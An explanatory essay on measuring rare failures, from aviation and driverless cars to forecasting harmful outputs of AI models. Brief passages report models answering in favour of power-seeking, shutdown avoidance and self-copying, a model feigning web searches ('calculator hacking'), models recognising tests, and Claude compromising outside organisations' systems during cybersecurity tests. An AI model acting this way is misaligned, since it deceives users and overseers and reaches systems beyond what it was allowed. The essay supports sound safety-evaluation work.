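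Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years.

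Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, but the resulting improvement slows, which limits what can be extrapolated from it. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only another long run without failure would rule that out.

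Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs until each reached a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Even for a slow program that handles one input a minute, finding the last fault would take 19 to 66 years with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three separately written versions of a program vote on each output, each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing that two versions almost never fail together would take just as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly, because such joint failures are at least as rare as system failures.

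Very reliable software could exist, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. Their example of success is the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers of that time because their products are used much more. ChatGPT receives three billion messages in little more than a day. If none of the replies contained a particular failure, the rule of three would put that failure's rate below one in a billion. But somebody would have to check every reply, and Butler and Finelli note of their own tests that deciding whether an answer is correct takes time too. ChatGPT would also handle about 300 times as many messages over the year, so a one-in-a-billion rate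 could still mean hundreds of failures. Developers can try to predict rare failures by extrapolating from smaller tests, but that requires further assumptions about how the failures are distributed.

### The driverless-car calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that their rate was no higher. If F is the failure rate per mile and C is the confidence level, the answer is

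n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F).

At 95% confidence, this comes to 275 million miles, which matches the result from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer. Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they happen more often. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers.

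Derek Jones, writing on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it starts. With 100,000 cars on public roads, mass use has already started, and the public bears the risk while the evidence is being collected.

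Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

But the 275 million figure assumes a record without deaths, and Waymo's record includes some. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding SUV hit a line of cars that included a Waymo stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports another death in September 2025, after a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas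 in a crash that also involved a Waymo, in August 2026, after the period covered by the mileage figure.

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of who was at fault. With two deaths, the 95% upper limit rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, and it takes about 578 million miles for that limit to fall to the human rate. At the human rate, one would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles. Two deaths in that distance are therefore compatible with a rate much lower than the human rate or twice as high.

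This comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to Waymo. This count attributes each death in a pile-up entirely to the one Waymo involved, while the national rate spreads it over the miles driven by all kinds of vehicle. Waymo's taxis also drive in different places from the average American, and the company advises against comparing them with national averages.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply that its taxis had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 50. Through June, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

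We can reasonably expect cars with far fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people too, but this infers the rate of one kind of crash from another, and it could miss a rare fault that has no minor version. In April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving cars stopped across the city and on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Adding up miles counts each one as a separate trial, so the total can give little warning of a fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

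### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides how long a system has run without failing, engineers usually know how they built it, which tests it passed and how similar systems have performed. Strigini argues that the realistic question is how much a driving record adds to the confidence that this knowledge already supports. Bayesian inference can combine the knowledge with the record, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could justify so detailed a prior.

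Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only one or two statements that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this system has no dangerous fault". They then use whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least reassuring result.

In a simple version, let θ be the assessor's confidence that there is no fault at all, so that p is zero. The worst case puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure rate p, low enough that the fault could have escaped notice so far but high enough to cause trouble later. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the lowest value, over all p, of

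[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m)] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Minimum chance that the next n uses are clean | Minimum chance that the next 10n uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

These figures are far better than the 9% that the uniform prior gives for a tenfold increase in use, but most of the improvement comes from the prior. Even with no operating record, an assessor who is 90% confident that there is no fault can promise a 90% chance of operation without failure. A record without failures raises this to only 93% for the next 10n uses.

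*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers the method as an alternative to Kalra and Paddock's. An earlier study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), notes that road testing can support extreme claims only if other evidence justifies very strong prior beliefs. Its partial solution is to pair the machine-learning system with a separate safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's payments could have a spending limit written in ordinary code. It is harder to think of an equivalent for a chatbot's advice, because the harm may lie in the meaning of the text.

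Claiming that a system has no faults is also too strong in many cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that driverless cars have had fatal software failures, so it assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for "safe enough". It also drops the assumption that tests are independent, and finds that a record with some failures can eventually support near-certainty that the rate is acceptably low. A long run of similar successes, by contrast, may only mean that the tests never reached the fault.

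### Extending use in steps

If a clean record supports only a limited amount of further use, a developer can expand gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach by Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer starts with a small deployment, calculates a conservative lower limit on the chance of getting through the next stage without failure, and expands as safe operation raises that limit.

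With the uniform prior, a developer who wants a 90% chance of completing each stage without a failure can extend the total record by only about 11% at a time. Going from n uses to 10n then takes about 22 stages. The chance of completing all of them without a failure is 0.9^22, or about 10%, the same as if the developer had expanded all at once.

Expanding use in small steps therefore doesn't make a first failure less likely by the time use reaches a given total. It does let the developer stop after a failure, and it means that an early failure shared by every copy of the system affects fewer people. This helps a great deal with faults that cause limited harm at first, but much less if the first failure could be an irreversible catastrophe, unless smaller failures give some warning.

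### When the system or its use changes

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Strigini agrees with critics that this assumption is normally false, but defends the calculations as a check on overconfidence, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

Waymo's system has changed over the course of its 270 million miles. The company keeps updating its software, has moved into new cities and is preparing a new type of vehicle. An update can also fail to solve the problem it was meant to fix. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its taxis were driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the update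 was fully in place. Waymo had reported no collisions from the problem.

Extensions of conservative Bayesian inference can reuse some of the evidence gathered before a situation changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to an area where difficult scenarios are less common (9% instead of 14%). The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the car. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, the conservative confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 90%. More evidence from the old area then adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about whether that evidence still applies.

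The same limit is more serious for AI models, which developers often replace within months. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and that nothing is known about its risk if it is more dangerous. Then the old model's clean record, however long, can't guarantee more than a 90% chance that the new model will avoid failure. The new model starts with no record of its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has used weeks of incident-free deployment as evidence, but even that is a short time compared with the use that may follow.

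A developer might appeal instead to its record across models. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for software development methods. If n products in a row have met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After eight successes, the ninth product therefore has a 10% chance of falling short. They thought even this estimate was optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and no one had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

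Conditions can change even while the model stays the same. People find new uses for it, companies connect it to new tools, and attackers keep looking for inputs that defeat its safeguards. A million ordinary conversations without a failure are good evidence about the next thousand ordinary conversations, but very little evidence about a thousand attempts by an attacker who learns from each attempt.

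## Forecasting rare failures of AI models

AI developers who only count failures in a test learn very little from a safe reply, because it looks the same whether the chance of a harmful one was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. They can learn more by asking a model the same question thousands of times, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible words, or building a less safe copy of it. These methods let them estimate failure rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, although the lowest estimates so far come from conditions much simpler than real use.

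### Repeating the same question

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always using the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 replies per request with the usual randomness, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Across the five models, the share ranged from 0.3% to 17% with one reply and from 18% to 99.5% with 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B's share was also 1.6% with one reply, but it rose to only 64% with 10,000.

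Broadwater tested models repeatedly, using an idea from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to make weak parts fail sooner. The equivalent for a language model is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Broadwater first ran a benchmark-style test, with three replies to each of about 90 prompts at temperature zero, and then collected more replies to each prompt at temperatures of up to 0.8. Models with similar benchmark scores could have substantially different failure rates. The study counts any reply not labelled safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish, so its failure rates are not rates of harm.

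Both studies measure failure on prompts chosen to be risky. Estimating the failure rate for a whole product also requires knowing how common such prompts are. If a model fails on one in 1,000 risky prompts, and one in 10,000 prompts is risky, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million.

Repetition alone is also an expensive way to find very low rates, because the rule of three applies to each question separately.

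### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In February 2025, Anthropic published a way to forecast failures among many more queries than a developer can test. It starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. The researchers use these probabilities to define three measures of risk. The table shows these measures for two invented sets of 100,000 queries.

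| Measure | Definition | Every query at 0.01% | One query at 90%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability of any query | 0.01% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries above a chosen threshold, here 50% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each query gets one reply | 99.995% | 90% |

Aggregate risk is the same thing as cumulative risk, except that the failure rate can differ from query to query:

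aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the first set, no single query looks dangerous, but at least one failure is almost certain. Anthropic's researchers also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

Much of the risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous queries, and a large deployment will probably contain worse ones than any in the test. To forecast how much worse, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

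s = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. As s rises, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s should fall in a straight line:

ln(share of queries above s) ≈ as + b, where a is negative.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Among n queries, about one should belong to the riskiest 1/n of all possible queries. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for s therefore gives a forecast of the worst score, which converts back into a probability:

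−ln(worst-query risk) ≈ C × n^(−k).

Here C and k are positive constants that come from the fitted line, with k = −1/a.

Suppose that, on the line, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 10%. Asking each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably have produced no failures.

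The other two measures also use the fitted line. In this example, the forecast reaches 10% at 100,000 queries, so the behaviour frequency for a 10% threshold is one in 100,000. To estimate aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment by drawing an elicitation probability for each query. They use the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries riskier than any in the test.

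### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to comply with such requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, a failure meant producing one specific sentence or key word. This greatly reduced the computation needed, because researchers can calculate the chance of an exact sentence from the model's word probabilities without sampling replies.

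The researchers compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Typical queries therefore strongly influence its forecast of the extreme ones. The table converts the study's average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples.

| Measure | Queries in the test | Queries in the simulated deployment | Error of the new method | Error of the baseline |
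|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Full set of queries | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The new method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the new one tends to overestimate risk. Its overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

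The method's forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, and a minority of much larger misses raised the average. Even a forecast that might be wrong by only a factor of ten is of little use to a developer who needs to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit. Such forecasts are more useful for choosing which problems to fix before release.

Counting one exact sentence also misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. At 100 replies per query, testing 1,000 queries takes 100,000 replies, which removes much of the saving.

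The method also worked on behaviour that no user had asked for. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company gives a model before customers use it, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

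In these experiments, the deployment was at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Even the largest deployment, with 500,000 queries, reused queries from a pool of 100,000. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day are more than six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000 queries. The researchers expect the method to extend that far, but it fits a line through ten points, so the forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. The ten points also may not be extreme enough to show how the worst queries behave.

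The forecasts also assume that deployment will bring more queries of the same kind. The study did not test the forecasts against new uses of a model or attackers who adapt.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling, a long-established technique for studying rare events, offers a cheaper way to measure the elicitation probability of a single query. Instead of waiting for the original model to fail, researchers sample replies from an altered copy that fails often, and then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives a reply x with probability p(x) and the altered copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k samples is

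failure rate ≈ (1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies.

Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of those. The original's estimated failure rate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. They keep the copy fairly close to the original, because a few replies with very large weights could otherwise dominate the estimate. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including one such failure.

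Because the estimates needed less compute, the researchers could also study the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the replies other people will get when they ask the same thing in their own words.

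A natural response is to measure many versions of each request and forecast from those. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to closely predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But they split the reworded requests at random, so most original requests would have had versions in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. Forecasting the risk from new questions on a far larger scale would be much harder.

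If the altered copy almost never produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, importance sampling will probably miss it and give an estimate that is too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and another AI model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from fairly small models, not agents that work through long tasks.

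Building the copy is also difficult when the failure is so rare that researchers have no examples of it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) need no examples because they train the copy in small steps to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, which direct sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate to within roughly 10%. For the rarest events on the smaller of their two models, 128 samples after training were typically enough to come within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

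The researchers kept these events simple so that they could calculate the true probabilities independently. In most, a particular word or word fragment appeared in a passage of at most 50 words or fragments. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training the copy also takes compute. The method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-word events rarer than one in 10 million, but about 60 times less efficient for one event with a probability of about one in 400.

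Another recent approach blends the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions. It measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common and extrapolates to the original. This also needs fewer samples, but it depends on the trend continuing where failures are too rare to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

To give a failure rate for a whole product, all of these methods need a realistic sample of what people will ask. For a new chatbot, the sample can come from people's conversations with the previous one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a method, Deployment Simulation. Before a release, OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks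 the replies for 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, lying about tools or helping with violence. The share of replies in each category is the forecast, which OpenAI can check against real conversations after the release.

Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge which conversations were tests, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

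Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the method to three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts for the first two were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them after it, before looking at the outcomes. According to OpenAI, the median error was 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15.

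Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. These cases include only prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half. Over all 27 comparisons for prohibited content, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

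Three of the existing test's six misses in the smaller group concerned extremist content. In each case, the test recorded no failures for either the old or the new model, so it forecast no change. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Deployment Simulation correctly forecast the direction of all three changes.

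For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was only about as accurate overall as the simpler assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. It is therefore useful mainly for predicting large changes, which matters more for a release decision than small gains in accuracy elsewhere.

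The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

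Realistic simulation will be harder for AI agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. To simulate the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original files and records of earlier tool use. A model did no better than chance at telling the simulated work from real work.

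### The rates that replay cannot reach

OpenAI states that, in these experiments, Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times per billion messages, or about 12,500 times a day at ChatGPT's reported volume in mid-2025. That may be tolerable for a factual error, but it would be far too often for a failure that could kill many people.

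Sample size limits how rare a failure an audit can measure. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 replies would appear only once on average in a sample of that size, and often not at all. Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more evidence than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations should reliably find a new kind only if it occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

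Larger samples would detect rarer failures, but Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, which applies the idea of importance sampling to user requests. Even this would miss failures that depend on abilities the previous model lacked, if the old conversations never required those abilities.

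Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They also used the public conversations to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

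Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a similar average error of about threefold, but the errors were some 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected to agents. WildChat consists largely of short exchanges, few of which resemble an agent's work on a long task. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a developer's claims about ordinary chat, but they need newer public data to check claims about agents.

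### A rate discovered afterwards

Developers discover some failures only when they review old records. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, several of its models had gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

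Anthropic disclosed three incidents in 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run per 23,500. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude treated the systems it found as part of the exercise.

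Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

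Four incidents in 481 million records is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first figure. The difference comes almost entirely from the choice of denominator. To estimate how often Claude would do this in the same situation, we would need the number of runs in which it had real internet access after being told it had none, and neither total is that number. The larger total includes many records with no sign of internet access. The smaller one counts runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have gained access, but leaves out those the first search missed.

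All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of set-up mistake, so they are better understood as a common-cause failure than as independent events. A forecast based on correctly isolated tests would have given little warning of them, because the dangerous condition would have been absent from every run. A record with no known incidents would not have been reassuring either, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

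## Aviation: from risk per flight hour to risk for the whole fleet

Aviation regulators state catastrophic risk per flight hour when they approve an aircraft design. When a dangerous fault appears later, they state fleet risk, which is the total risk from all aircraft of that design over a stated period. For Boeing's 737 MAX, the risk per hour looked tolerable under one official guideline, but the fleet risk was hundreds of times too high. Neither figure directly gave the risk over the few months before a repair.

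### The one-in-a-billion target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of each "failure condition", a dangerous state that system failures can produce, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Conditions with worse effects have lower limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, gives the limits as average probabilities per flight hour.

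| Class | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or death or serious injury for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

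The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators put the chance of a severe accident from any cause at about one in a million per flight hour, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10% of such accidents. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore have a probability of no more than 10^−7 per hour. Checking this by adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

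10^−6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^−9.

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was assumed for convenience rather than counted. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would meet the target for every condition but have three times the intended risk. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat them as goals or forecasts for the accident rate.

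Testing can't demonstrate a rate this low, as Butler and Finelli showed, so manufacturers usually calculate it from component failure rates. Suppose a catastrophe requires two components to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance is one in 10 billion per hour, a tenth of the target. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance is about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the target.

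In addition to the calculation, the FAA therefore requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It counts a group of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also limits how often a hidden fault may be present. In one FAA example, a hidden fault is present on 0.4% of flights and becomes catastrophic only if a second, much rarer failure occurs. The combined probability is one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because the hidden fault may be present on no more than 0.1% of flights.

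The FAA's qualitative standard for a catastrophic failure condition limits cumulative risk: the condition should not be expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. How well the numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour matches that standard depends on the size of the fleet. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a fleet of 100 flies 9 million hours, and a failure condition at the limit has a 0.9% chance of occurring over the fleet's life. For a fleet of 4,800, which flies 432 million hours, the chance is 35%. If the larger fleet had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, about 43 catastrophic accidents would be expected.

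### How TARAM calculates risk

The FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger from a fault that appears in aircraft already in service. It issued a handbook for the method in 2011 and released a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). An analyst using the draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* needs seven inputs to study a fault with a constant rate.

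| Symbol | Input |
|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs per flight hour |
| U | Flight hours per aircraft per day |
| Σ | Number of aircraft affected |
| T | Length of the period in days |
| CP | Chance that the fault leads to a particular kind of accident |
| FIR | Deaths in such an accident, including on the ground, per person on board |
| EO | Number of people on board |

Multiplying all seven gives the expected number of deaths across the fleet:

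fleet risk = (F × U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR × EO.

The part in brackets is the expected number of times the fault will occur. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the analyst leaves out EO and gets a number of "weighted events", where a crash that kills everyone on board counts as one.

Individual risk is the chance per flight hour that the fault will kill a given person on board:

individual risk = F × CP × FIR.

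This figure is often an average. But if some flights are known to be more dangerous, for example because a hidden fault persists from one flight to the next, the analyst uses the risk on those flights, provided at least ten of them are likely to occur. If groups of aircraft have different risks, the analyst uses the figure for the group with the highest risk.

The FAA wants best estimates of risk rather than cautious ones, because exaggerated risks could draw resources away from other safety work. If a fault has never occurred in n flight hours, the handbook's estimate of its rate is 0.693/n, the rate that would give a 50% chance of no occurrences in that time. This is less than a quarter of 3/n, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

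A fault is a candidate for mandatory repair if the expected number of deaths over the fleet's remaining life is above 3, or the number of weighted events is above 0.02. The two guidelines match for an aircraft carrying 150 people. Individual risk above one in 10 million per flight hour is also a warning sign. FAA managers can depart from these guidelines.

The draft has separate guidelines for risk during the time it takes to make the repair. Expected deaths in that period should normally stay below 3, or below 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic crash. The FAA should consider urgent action if individual risk exceeds one in a million per hour, and aircraft should not carry passengers if it exceeds one in 100,000 per hour.

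### Why the FAA needs both measures

Suppose ten aircraft have a fault that has a one-in-a-million chance per flight hour of causing a crash that kills everyone on board, and repairs will take two months. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, together they will fly 5,000 hours in that time. The expected number of crashes is only 0.005, but everyone on board faces a risk ten times the individual guideline.

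Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing such a crash and affects 4,800 aircraft for 30 years. The individual risk is a hundredth of the guideline, but the expected number of crashes is 0.43, more than twenty times the guideline for the fleet.

The second fault would meet the certification target exactly. A fleet of that size would need a rate of about one crash in 20 billion hours to stay within 0.02 crashes. The FAA keeps the two standards separate by telling analysts not to use TARAM to judge whether an earlier certification was valid.

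### The 737 MAX projection

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle, and new flight-control software, MCAS, responded by pushing the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to tell pilots about the recovery procedure. FlightGlobal points out that the directive did not mention MCAS.

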